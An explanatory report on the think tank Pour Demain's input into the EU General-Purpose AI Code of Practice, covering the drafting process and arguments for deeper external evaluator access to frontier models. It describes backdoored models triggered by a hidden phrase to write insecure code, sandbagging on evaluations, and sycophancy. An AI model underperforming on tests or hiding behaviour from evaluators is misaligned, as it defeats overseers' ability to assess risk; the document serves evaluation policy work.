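# Pour Demain's input on the EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice

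## Pour Demain and the start of the drafting process in 2024

Pour Demain (French for "for tomorrow") is a think tank of Swiss origin that works on AI policy in Switzerland and the EU. In 2024 and 2025 it argued for strong safety and security provisions in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The Code covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which companies build into many products. Independent experts wrote the Code between autumn 2024 and July 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on these models, organised their work.

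Pour Demain's main request was that external evaluators, who test a model independently of the company that developed it, get much deeper access to the most capable models than they usually do. About 1,000 participants took part in the drafting, and the AI Office reported their responses to its opening consultation only in aggregate. An account of one think tank's contribution therefore has to start with the organisation itself and how the process worked.

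### The organisation and its staff

OECD's *David Marti*, a profile of the programme manager who then ran Pour Demain's AI work, describes Pour Demain as a Swiss think tank. Weblaw's *David Marti*, which gives Marti's title as AI Policy Lead, describes it as a European one. Both give it much the same mission, which is to work where technology and policy meet and to develop recommendations in dialogue with science, politics, civil society and industry.

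Most of the early publications that Weblaw lists are about Switzerland. In 2022, Marti and Luca Schaufelberger published a white paper on monitoring AI and, that November, an article in the newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* arguing that Switzerland needed a clearer view of the technology. A study of AI in Swiss critical infrastructure followed in 2023. In July 2024, as the EU process was getting under way, Marti published an article on the Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty separate from EU law. The titles suggest that AI oversight was a theme for Pour Demain before the Code existed. Marti has a background in physics, data science and technology policy, and previously worked at the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment and at a renewable energy company.

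Jimmy Farrell is the person at Pour Demain most visibly tied to the Code. According to OECD's *Jimmy Farrell*, Farrell was its EU AI Policy Lead and had earlier worked on the AI Act in the secretariat of the European Parliament's Internal Market and Consumer Protection committee, which co-led Parliament's work on the law. Farrell had also worked with industry on digital and financial technology policy at a public affairs consultancy. Tech Policy Press' *Jimmy Farrell* later lists the title as EU AI Policy Co-Lead. This background is useful for influencing the Code, since much of the work was turning general phrases in the Act into specific commitments, and Farrell had seen Parliament's part in writing those phrases.

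Farrell also co-wrote *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025), which makes the case for deeper access at length. The paper lists Farrell's affiliation as Pour Demain and the first author, Alejandro Tlaie, as independent. It is good evidence of what Pour Demain's EU lead was arguing in March 2025, but somewhat weaker evidence that the organisation formally held this position.

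None of the staff profiles mentions who funds Pour Demain, so they don't show whether any donor had a stake in the Code. The EU's Transparency Register, where organisations that seek to influence the EU institutions declare their finances, is the natural place to check. The OECD lists Marti under "Business" and Farrell under "Civil society", but this doesn't clarify the funding either, because the two may simply have filled in a form differently.

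### What the AI Act requires of providers

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The rules have two layers and bind the provider, which is the company or body that develops a model and places it on the EU market.

Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model has four basic duties. It must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office and national authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their own systems, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose systemic risk. The questionnaire that the AI Office sent out in 2024 lists what the documentation includes, such as the model's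 architecture and number of parameters, the source of the training data and how the provider cleaned it, the amount of computation used for training, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The questionnaire is reproduced in, among other places, *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), the reply from COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain.

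Article 55 adds further obligations for providers of models with systemic risk. In the Act, this means a risk of large-scale harm across the EU that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models. These providers must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

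It is much less clear who should do the testing. The documentation list in the AI Office's questionnaire, which follows an annex to the Act, includes a description of any measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing". Under that wording, a provider could do all the testing in-house and still describe it accurately. The Code was therefore the obvious place to give outside evaluators a firm role, which Pour Demain's proposals aimed to do.

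Under Article 51, a model can enter the systemic-risk class by two routes. The first is having "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will. It may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The second route is a decision by the Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The criteria for this decision, listed in an annex, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. Training computation is a crude measure of danger, but a provider can estimate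 it before training ends, when the finished model's benchmark results and number of users are not yet known.

Neither article contains much detail on how to carry out these duties, so Article 56 tasks the AI Office with encouraging and facilitating codes of practice. Providers can rely on these codes until the European standards bodies produce harmonised technical standards. In the published Code, the chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and the chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55. The safety and security chapter, which is the one that matters for Pour Demain, concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

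According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show compliance with the Act by adhering to the Code, with less administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they used other methods. Companies that don't sign are still bound by the Act and have to prove compliance another way. The law firm Crowell & Moring was more guarded about the benefit. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* warns that adherence is not in itself conclusive evidence of compliance, and the firm denied that the Code provides legal certainty. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because signing changes how a company demonstrates compliance but doesn't prevent regulators from finding that it has broken the law.

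Signing also brought a more immediate benefit. Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the AI Office promised not to reproach signatories that failed to implement every commitment straight after signing. Until 2 August 2026, it would treat them as acting in good faith and work with them towards full compliance. The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Because most of the leading Western developers signed, a sentence in the Code about external evaluators could have real consequences, although signing was voluntary.

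### How the drafting worked

The AI Office opened the process at the end of July 2024 with invitations to answer the questionnaire and to register for the drafting, which would run through a large assembly called the plenary. Registrations were due by 25 August and questionnaire replies by 10 September, a deadline the AI Office later moved to 18 September. An organisation could do either or both, so a reply to the questionnaire does not show that it took part in the plenary, or vice versa.

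The plenary first met on 30 September 2024 and divided into four working groups. Their names appear on the comment form for the first draft, which is available as COMMUNIA's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024):

- Working Group 1: transparency and copyright-related rules
- Working Group 2: identification and assessment of systemic risk
- Working Group 3: technical mitigation of systemic risk
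- Working Group 4: governance mitigation of systemic risk

Three of the four groups dealt with the small class of models under Article 55. An organisation could send representatives to several groups, and its point of contact had to tick on the form every group in which a colleague took part. External evaluation could plausibly come up in more than one group, since testing is part of risk assessment and choosing who does the testing is a matter of governance.

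The AI Office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups, and these experts wrote each draft and revised it after taking comments from participants. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) puts the final number of these experts at 13 and the number of stakeholders with input at over 1,000. The stakeholders included model providers, smaller companies, academics, AI safety experts, rightsholders and civil society organisations. This structure gives the chairs a great deal of discretion. Because hundreds of people comment on the same paragraphs and often ask for opposite things, a change between two drafts can rarely be attributed to anyone other than the chairs.

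Model providers, as the Code's main addressees, could also contribute to the process at a workshop on 23 October 2024 (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025). There is a reasonable case for this, since the chairs needed to know what the companies could do in practice, and a voluntary code that no company signs is of little use. But it also let companies discuss the Code with the drafters in a setting that think tanks and other civil society groups did not share.

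The first draft came out on 14 November 2024. The chairs based it partly on the replies to the questionnaire, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), so the summer consultation was a real chance to shape the starting text. Participants then had two weeks, until 28 November, to comment through a dedicated platform, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*. The draft covered topics ranging from web crawling to catastrophic risk, so the deadline was probably easier to meet for organisations with staff already working full-time on the subject.

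A second draft followed in December 2024 and a third in March 2025. In their introduction to the third, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs said that since the second draft they had mainly streamlined and clarified the text and added essential detail, and they promised one more round of improvement based on feedback. The final Code was due to be presented at a closing plenary in May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, more than two months after the original deadline, according to Agence Europe's *‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’ unveiled in extremis by European Commission*. The Commission and the member states still had to assess and approve it, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), and the rules were due to apply on 2 August. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) write in *The European Union's AI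 code of practice*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, that the Code had been at the centre of heated discussions.

### The explainer and the public record

Pour Demain's first traceable contribution was an introduction to the Code for a general audience, which Farrell wrote with Tekla Emborg of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. An automated repost, RegImpact's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2024), is dated 3 July 2024, some weeks before the AI Office opened its consultation and nine days before the AI Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal. The Code did not yet exist, and few people outside Brussels had heard of it.

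Farrell and Emborg present the Code in the opening lines of their explainer as one of the most important mechanisms for enforcing the Act. They last updated the text on 14 August 2025, and these lines cannot date from July 2024 in their current form because they describe the Code's development in the past tense. RegImpact also adds a checklist for start-up founders that is unconnected to Farrell or Emborg. The explainer does show that Pour Demain's EU lead was following the Code from the very start and thought it important. It is an introduction for outsiders rather than a submission to the drafters.

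The 2024 questionnaire would have been the first formal occasion for a submission. It had a section on models with systemic risk, with questions on which risks to cover, how to identify and assess them, how to mitigate them by technical means and how providers should govern themselves internally. Respondents could attach their own document, which helped because some comment boxes held only 700 characters. The AI Office reserved the right to publish individual replies but promised only a summary based on aggregated data, without direct quotation of any respondent, and it reported the results in that form. The summary therefore shows how opinion divided between broad groups of respondents, but not what any one organisation wrote.

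The individual replies that are easy to find are therefore the ones that respondents chose to post. These respondents include COMMUNIA, the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2024), and the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank that made recommendations in support of AI innovation. Some participants also published their comments on the drafts that followed. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, posted its comments on the first draft and cited transparency of the process as one of its reasons in *EU AI Act*. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) announced its comments on the third draft and disclosed that it belonged to Working Groups 1, 2 and 4.

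No comparable reply from Pour Demain to the 2024 consultation has been found. The organisation may have sent one without publishing it, posted one somewhere obscure, or sent none. It is also not known which working groups its staff joined. Groups 2 and 4 would fit its interests, but that is a guess. Few, if any, of its written comments on the later drafts are public. The public material is work that Farrell signed by name, such as the explainer and the paper with Tlaie.

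Farrell's work with Emborg does not justify filling the gap with submissions from organisations that wanted similar things, particularly the Future of Life Institute. Two people can agree on how to explain a law while their employers ask for different things from it. The employers may differ on important details of evaluators' access, such as which models outsiders should test, how deep their access should go and who should choose them.

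## Pour Demain's case for deeper outside testing of models

Pour Demain's position is easiest to document on how deep evaluators' access to models should go. The think tank released a policy brief on this question in late 2024 or somewhat earlier, and Tlaie and Farrell made a longer case in a March 2025 paper.

No public copy of the original brief has been found. The only account of its contents is *Model Access for Evaluations*, a short post by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for analysing data and models without handing them over. According to the post, Pour Demain argued that black-box testing, in which evaluators see only a model's inputs and outputs, was not enough for a thorough evaluation under the Code. It wanted to combine black-box testing with two deeper forms of access. OpenMined's list of posts places the summary between items dated 31 October and 12 December 2024,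 so the brief came out around the time of the first draft or earlier. The brief also highlighted OpenMined's work with the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models, which gave OpenMined a reason to welcome it. The summary is probably right about the main request, but it omits which models the request covered and who would choose the evaluators.

The first version of the paper is dated 10 March 2025. The chairs' next draft came out a day later (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025), so the paper was available for the last round of comments. Tlaie later joined Pour Demain and gives that affiliation in a follow-up on the same subject, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 paper is therefore somewhat more likely to reflect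 the organisation's view as well as Farrell's.

### Three kinds of access

The brief takes two of its three terms from Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), whose paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* introduced them. Pour Demain was therefore bringing an existing academic argument into the drafting of the Code.

Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Ordinary users have roughly the same access, although evaluators sometimes get more, such as a version of the model not trained to refuse harmful requests.

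White-box access gives evaluators full access to the model's internals, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can copy the model. De facto white-box access is a compromise that lets evaluators run any analysis on the internals without letting them take the weights away.

Outside-the-box access covers information about how the provider built and tested the model, such as source code, documentation, training data and internal test results.

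The comparison below follows Casper and colleagues.

| What an evaluator can do | Black-box | De facto white-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run test questions and hand-written attacks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use the model's internals to search for attacks | No | Yes | No |
| Study how the model represents concepts | No | Yes | No |
| Train the model further on new examples (fine-tuning) | No | Yes | No |
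| Examine training data and development methods | No | No | Yes |
| Copy the model's weights | No | No | No |

Pour Demain asks for access to both the model and its documents because outside testers need the documents to see what went into the model and need the model itself to run it. The boundaries between types of access are less clear in practice, since some companies let paying customers fine-tune their models, and Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as intermediate, "grey-box" access.

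### What tests of inputs and outputs can miss

Black-box testing is limited mainly because a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try. Evaluators have to guess which ones matter, and their conclusions depend on how well they guess. Testing can prove that a model does something dangerous by producing an example, but it can't prove that the model never will, however many harmless answers it gives.

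Tlaie and Farrell use the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose someone has planted examples in a coding model's training data that make it write insecure code whenever a request contains a particular five-word sequence. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^20 such sequences. An evaluator who tries a million of them at random has a one in 100 trillion chance of hitting the trigger. The model passes the evaluation because it behaves normally on every other input.

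An evaluator with de facto white-box access has much better odds than one guessing at random. They could work backwards from insecure code to the five words using the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would alter the output. They could also disturb the model's internal state directly and see whether it produces insecure code, without ever finding the five words. With access to the training data, they might come across the planted examples. None of these methods is certain to work. Gradient-based search is harder on text than on images because a word can't change by a tiny amount, and the evaluator must already suspect insecure code.

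Safety training can also hide a dangerous ability, which is a more ordinary problem than a backdoor. If a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, an evaluator can't tell from the refusal whether the model is able to. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model can therefore check for hidden abilities. These matter even if the public can use the model only through a chat window, because users may find a way around the refusals or thieves may steal the weights.

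Models may also perform worse on a test than they could, which researchers call sandbagging. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, warned that its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model in 2025 was "not robust to sandbagging" and that it had limited information for interpreting the results. The Future of Life Institute (2026) concludes that METR could not have detected deliberate underperformance without access to the model's internal reasoning. That claim is stronger than METR's, and it only partly supports Pour Demain's case. If "internal reasoning" means the text that a model writes out before answering, an evaluator can read it without access to the model's gradients or weights, and Charnock and colleagues count this as black-box access. Some weaknesses of outside testing could therefore be fixed with less access than Pour Demain wanted.

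### What a look inside adds

Deeper access could in principle provide evidence that a problem is absent, which black-box tests are bad at. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an evaluator worries that a model gives different answers to conservatives and liberals. With black-box access, they can try many conversations and look for differences, but white-box access also lets them train a small program, called a probe, to guess the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the probe fails, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics, and so can't be adjusting its answers to them.

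This test is clever but not conclusive. The probe may miss information that is present in a form it can't detect. Success would also prove little, since a model can represent a fact without acting on it. Still, the evaluator learns something from the result about conversations they never tried.

Documents and data also help evaluators interpret test results. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams. The drawing looks less like impressive reasoning if the training data included some of the many TikZ animals that people have posted online. The same doubt applies to dangerous abilities, because a model that has memorised one recipe poses a different risk from a model that can devise new ones. Evaluators don't necessarily need a copy of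 the data to investigate this. *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, by OpenMined and the research group EleutherAI, describes a demonstration in which outsiders could query a training dataset that was not public.

Some companies have disputed the need for deeper access. While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. This view has some merit, because harm to the public comes from what a model does, and black-box tests measure that directly. But Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from people who used white-box methods on an open model and then tried the results on the closed ones. An evaluator with only black-box access may therefore be less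 well equipped than the people the tests are supposed to guard against.

### Why people outside the company should look

A provider's staff already have full access to the model, so the argument so far could justify better internal testing alone. The case for outside testers rests on incentives. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists conflicts of interest among the main problems when companies assess their own models. A company that has spent heavily on a model and announced a release date has an incentive not to find a serious flaw shortly before that date. It can also decide which results to publish.

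Outside testers with shallow access don't solve this. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a provider could let evaluators test one version of a model and then sell another, so outsiders need a reliable way to identify the version they tested. Providers also usually decide who gets access. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that this lets them favour research that fits their priorities or threatens them less commercially. The same concern applies to Pour Demain's proposal, because an evaluator whom the provider picks and pays, and may not invite back, is not fully independent, however deep the access.

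In March 2025, the think tank interface described outside assessment as an independent review of the provider's risk management together with a series of tests. It called making this assessment mandatory before release arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting process. Pour Demain's argument about access mostly concerns the tests. It would apply even if assessment were voluntary, because an evaluator with black-box access has the same blind spots either way.

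### The security objection and the proposed safeguards

The main objection to deeper access, and a serious one, is that it could leak the model or the provider's trade secrets. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that training a leading commercial model cost tens of millions of dollars, and a thief who copies the weights gets the result for almost nothing. Even partial access carries risks, since researchers have worked out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. An evaluator who works for several companies could also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

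Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If a provider sees the questions, it can train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test becomes useless. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous in themselves. Tlaie and Farrell devote the second part of their paper to the security of remote evaluations, and look for safeguards that protect both providers and evaluators. They give no cost figures, so this section instead describes who would have to do what.

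With a research interface, the provider keeps the model on its own servers and lets evaluators request analyses, such as fine-tuning or measuring internal activity, through a special application programming interface (API). The evaluators receive only the results. This mainly requires engineering time to build and supervise the interface. Parts of the work are routine, as OpenAI already offered fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 this way. An interface flexible enough for any white-box analysis is much harder to build, and in 2024 Casper and colleagues described its design as an open area of research. Some outputs that look harmless would let an evaluator reconstruct the model's weights, so someone has to decide which requests to refuse. If the provider alone decides, it can also refuse requests it finds inconvenient, so Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes over refusals.

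With **mock models**, evaluators get complete access to a stand-in for the model and its data, write and debug their tests on it, and then submit the finished tests to run on the real one. This reduces the time anyone spends working on the sensitive system. But the provider has to build a stand-in that resembles the original closely enough, and evaluators can't easily investigate unexpected results from the real model. When Casper and colleagues described this method, it was a proposal rather than an established practice.

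**Secure enclaves** are protected areas of a computer chip that can run a program without revealing its contents, even to the machine's operator. A provider can supply a model and an evaluator can supply a test without either seeing what the other supplied. This technology has advanced the most since Tlaie and Farrell wrote. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tried the approach with OpenMined's software, but only on public data and GPT-2, a small public model from 2019. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a later pilot with Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluation group AVERI and then Singapore's AI safety institute tested the model without seeing its weights, and Google DeepMind could not see their prompts or the responses.

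The pilot shows that enclaves can work with a real commercial model. However, the evaluators sent prompts and read responses, so it was a very secure black-box test and doesn't yet show that outsiders can study a closed model's internals this way. Enclaves also remain cumbersome. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues noted that all parties still had to be online at the same time.

**Cryptographic proofs.** A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider demonstrate that a statement is true, for instance that it ran a certain test on a certain model, without revealing anything else. These proofs require a lot of computation. Charnock and colleagues expect that such privacy tools will have to become more efficient on large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale, so they could help later but not in the Code's first years.

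**Secure rooms.** Evaluators can travel to the provider's premises and work on its machines under supervision. This gives them more freedom than an API does, but it requires travel, staff screening and a room that the provider has to run. The method is well established in other fields, such as nuclear oversight, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit facilities in person. Secure rooms may be the quickest way to get deep access to a closed model, because they depend least on new technology.

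A provider can give evaluators temporary accounts with access only to what they need, and log every file they open. These measures are common in corporate security and mainly take staff time. They make misuse easier to trace but don't stop people from remembering what they have seen.

Confidentiality agreements and written terms of engagement are cheap and familiar. Financial auditors also work under common standards and legal rules against conflicts of interest, and regulators can punish violations. AI evaluation has no comparable profession. Legal measures also work mostly by deterrence. If stolen model weights are put online, a court can award damages but can't recover the weights.

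These measures answer much of the objection. Casper and colleagues argue that they could bring the risk close to that of practices companies already accept. They add that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, since rivals regularly try to hire them. The argument seems right for a few evaluators in a secure room, but less convincing for remote access by many organisations, where the best tools are the least developed.

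### How well the case holds up

Even if the access is secure, evaluators might not learn much from a model's internals. Tlaie and Farrell put great weight on understanding them, but interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, was far from mature. In 2024, Casper and colleagues, who favour white-box access, called methods for identifying a model's knowledge imperfect and thorough analysis of large models an open challenge.

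The later evidence is encouraging but limited. Charnock and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which white-box methods uncovered harmful behaviour that ordinary testing had missed, and they write that probes may help to identify sandbagging. The successes came on open models, though, and as of January 2026 they knew of no case in which external evaluators had piloted white-box access on a closed one. Because Tlaie is a co-author, this concession comes from Pour Demain's own side. They think companies can clearly provide grey-box access, such as fine-tuning and next-word probabilities, but describe full white-box access as more experimental. They suggest using it when, for example, a model's capabilities have jumped sharply and the decision to release it depends on the results.

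Given the doubt about interpretability, the case for deeper access is strongest for methods that don't depend on interpreting a model's internals. Evaluators can fine-tune a model to see what it can do, or use gradients to find inputs that make it fail, without understanding how it works. They can check the results by reading what the model writes. A request that put fine-tuning first would have been easier to defend in 2025 than one for every possible analysis.

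The other doubt is whether there are enough evaluators, and Tlaie and Farrell accept that the lack of an established community is a valid concern. Deeper testing requires rarer skills than writing prompts and takes longer. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests, and that white-box work would probably need more than 20 business days. They report that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

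The shortage of evaluators is less of a problem than it would be under a law covering thousands of companies. Only a few providers have models with systemic risk, so a small number of competent teams could do much of the testing. A firm expectation of deep access might also lead more people to become evaluators, because there is little reason to train specialists in white-box testing when no company will let them do it. But this would take years, and the Act's rules were due to apply in August 2025. The shortage is therefore a good reason to phase in the deepest access, rather than leave it out.

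### What the two texts ask for

Between them, the brief and the paper make four main requests on evaluation:

- Evaluations under the Code should combine black-box testing with de facto white-box and outside-the-box access (the brief).
- People outside the provider should be able to carry out these deeper evaluations (the paper).
- Secure technology and other safeguards should protect the provider's model and data as well as the evaluators (the paper, with the brief pointing to OpenMined's work as one example of the technology).
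- External assessments should follow a transparent framework that can expand as more models need testing (the paper).

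## Outside testing and systemic risk in the three drafts, November 2024 to June 2025

The chairs published drafts of the Code on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. All three provided for some outside assessment of the most capable models before release, but the conditions changed each time. The chairs also shortened the list of risks that every signatory had to assess and rewrote the protection for whistleblowers.

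The public record of Pour Demain's part in these rounds consists of only three documents: the brief on access, the paper by Tlaie and Farrell, and a joint letter on the list of risks, which the organisation signed in March 2025. In the opening statement of the March draft, the chairs counted 354 written submissions on the November draft and 336 on the December one. No submission from Pour Demain on any of the three drafts has been found, nor has any press comment by its staff.

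### External assessment before release

The requirement was broad and vague at first. Under the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of models with systemic risk, for example by the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators". The draft had no exemptions, but what signatories had to do depended almost entirely on the meaning of "sufficient" and "appropriate". The chairs attached open questions about when outside assessment would be unnecessary or even counterproductive, and how the depth of access to models and documentation should vary with the risk. Pour Demain's brief was close to a direct answer to the question about access, whether or not the organisation submitted it.

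The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) narrowed the requirement. Signatories would commit to "having qualified external assessors conduct relevant parts of risk assessment" for a risk they had identified only if they couldn't show that their model added nothing to the danger from models already on the EU market, or if they lacked the expertise or information to assess that risk themselves. A signatory that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own assessment and explain why.

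The chairs said providers had told them that there were too few mature evaluators, that outside assessment might be onerous and unnecessary, and that it could turn into a system of prior approval. Other participants wanted compulsory testing before deployment. Under the chairs' compromise, the results were due only when the company released the model, and companies could disagree with the assessors as long as they recorded the disagreement. An assessor therefore could not block a release, which largely answers the worry about prior approval but also shows that the requirement was modest.

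The March draft reversed the default. According to the text in Digital Watch, from 2 November 2025 signatories would need "independent external assessors" for all the systemic risks they identified, unless the model qualified for one of two exemptions. The first covered models that a company had "safely derived" from another model. The second covered any model that was "similarly safe as or safer than" one already on the market. The company had to know the older model well. That model had to be free of known serious flaws, and it had to have either gone through the Code's risk process or been on the market before 2 May 2025.

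If a company with such a model built a successor that scored higher on a leading test of hacking ability, the successor would need outside assessors. To count as similarly safe, it would have to score the same or lower on all relevant tests of capability and risk. A smaller, cheaper version with lower scores and no new features would probably be exempt. On paper, the exemption was narrow where it mattered most, for models that advance the state of the art, but its weakness was that the company would make the comparison itself.

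WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, was more critical, arguing that the March draft gave companies significant room to avoid outside assessment by citing internal expertise or similarly safe models. The criticism about similarly safe models is fair, but the measure contained no exemption for internal expertise. The chairs had dropped that test from the December draft.

The March draft also let companies go without an outside assessor if they could not find a qualified one. They had to use best efforts to search, for instance through a public call lasting at least two weeks, and could reject anyone who refused to protect confidential information. If the search failed, they only had to take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk was acceptable. The delay until November 2025 was a concession to participants who thought the evaluation field was too immature.

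The March text was promising for Pour Demain on depth of access, but unspecific. It would give assessors "sufficient access, information, time, and resources", to the extent that they needed these to assess the risks effectively. The details were in a separate measure that also covered companies' internal testing. One lobbying submission asked the chairs to replace that measure's emphasis on white-box or grey-box access with a more flexible approach, which suggests that deeper access was contested by then. Tlaie and Farrell's paper predates the draft, so it cannot be responding to this wording.

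The chairs were more specific about research after release, but they reduced the access researchers would get. In December, they asked for "non-restrictive access to deployed models". After complaints, they clarified in March that API access would be enough. Researchers would get free credits and could apply to study versions without certain safeguards, but this is much less access than they would need to examine a model's internals.

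### The dispute over compulsory assessment

Industry groups objected to the March draft as soon as it appeared. Kroet's *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code* quotes Boniface de Champris of CCIA, a technology lobby group, criticising "burdensome external risk assessments". Elias Papadopoulos of DOT Europe, which represents internet companies, argued that third-party assessment was "not an obligation in the AI Act itself". The Decoder, a news site, had observed much the same about the November draft.

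This is a correct reading of Article 55. The article requires providers to assess systemic risks and to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it doesn't specify who should do this. Recital 114, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. A company with a capable and honest internal team could therefore meet the duty without outside testers.

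Internal testing may still not always be enough, because Article 55 requires companies to assess the risks properly and some may be unable to do so alone. The December draft gave the example of assessments that require sensitive national security information. A company without access to it might need a government body's help to comply, even though the article doesn't mention such bodies. The words "as appropriate" in the recital also suggest that outside testing is sometimes the right choice, and the chairs relied on this recital when they set out the conditions in December.

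The Code was also voluntary, so the chairs could include good practice that the Act did not strictly require. Companies could reasonably reply that the Code was meant to explain existing duties, and that regulators might come to treat its terms as the normal standard even for companies that hadn't signed. But that argument supports exemptions and alternative ways to comply, both of which were available, rather than omitting outside assessment altogether.

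The fullest public case for compulsory assessment came from the think tank interface. Soder and Oueslati's *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (2025) compared internal assessment to companies writing and grading their own tests. They argued that this matters especially for general-purpose models, because testers have so much discretion over their methods that a biased tester can easily get a convenient answer. They cited Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as companies whose internal checks had failed.

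They also argued that compulsory assessment would help European business. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model usually can't demand proof that the model is safe, whereas a car manufacturer can demand it from a parts supplier. An independent assessment would give all these customers some assurance at once, and would cost little compared with the millions or billions a developer spends on training. Steady demand for assessments would also draw new evaluators into the market.

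Soder and Oueslati therefore wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a company found no qualified assessor within four weeks. This was stricter than the March draft because a company could not claim an exemption on the grounds that its model was similar to an older one. Companies would also have had to pay outsiders to assess minor variants of models that others had already examined, which seems a poor use of scarce evaluators.

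The argument about incentives is strong, but it concerns what the rules should be, not what Article 55 already requires. Their legal comparisons are even slight evidence that Article 55 does not require outside assessment. They note that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, subjects the largest platforms to outside scrutiny every year, and that medical devices and machines can also need third-party assessment. In those cases, lawmakers wrote the requirement into the law. The AI Act contains no such requirement for general-purpose models, and it lets providers of most high-risk AI systems check their own compliance.

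No public statement shows whether Pour Demain preferred a default like interface's or the narrower conditions of December. Tlaie and Farrell wanted outsiders to be able to carry out deep evaluations, which is compatible with either.

### The list of systemic risks

The drafts also had to specify which risks companies must assess, which determined what outside assessors would examine. The March draft required outside assessors only for risks that the provider had identified. If a company decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk of its model, nobody outside the company had to test for it before release.

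The list of compulsory risks shrank from six to five to four, though part of the reduction was reorganisation. The wording for the optional risks also changed.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
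| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control |
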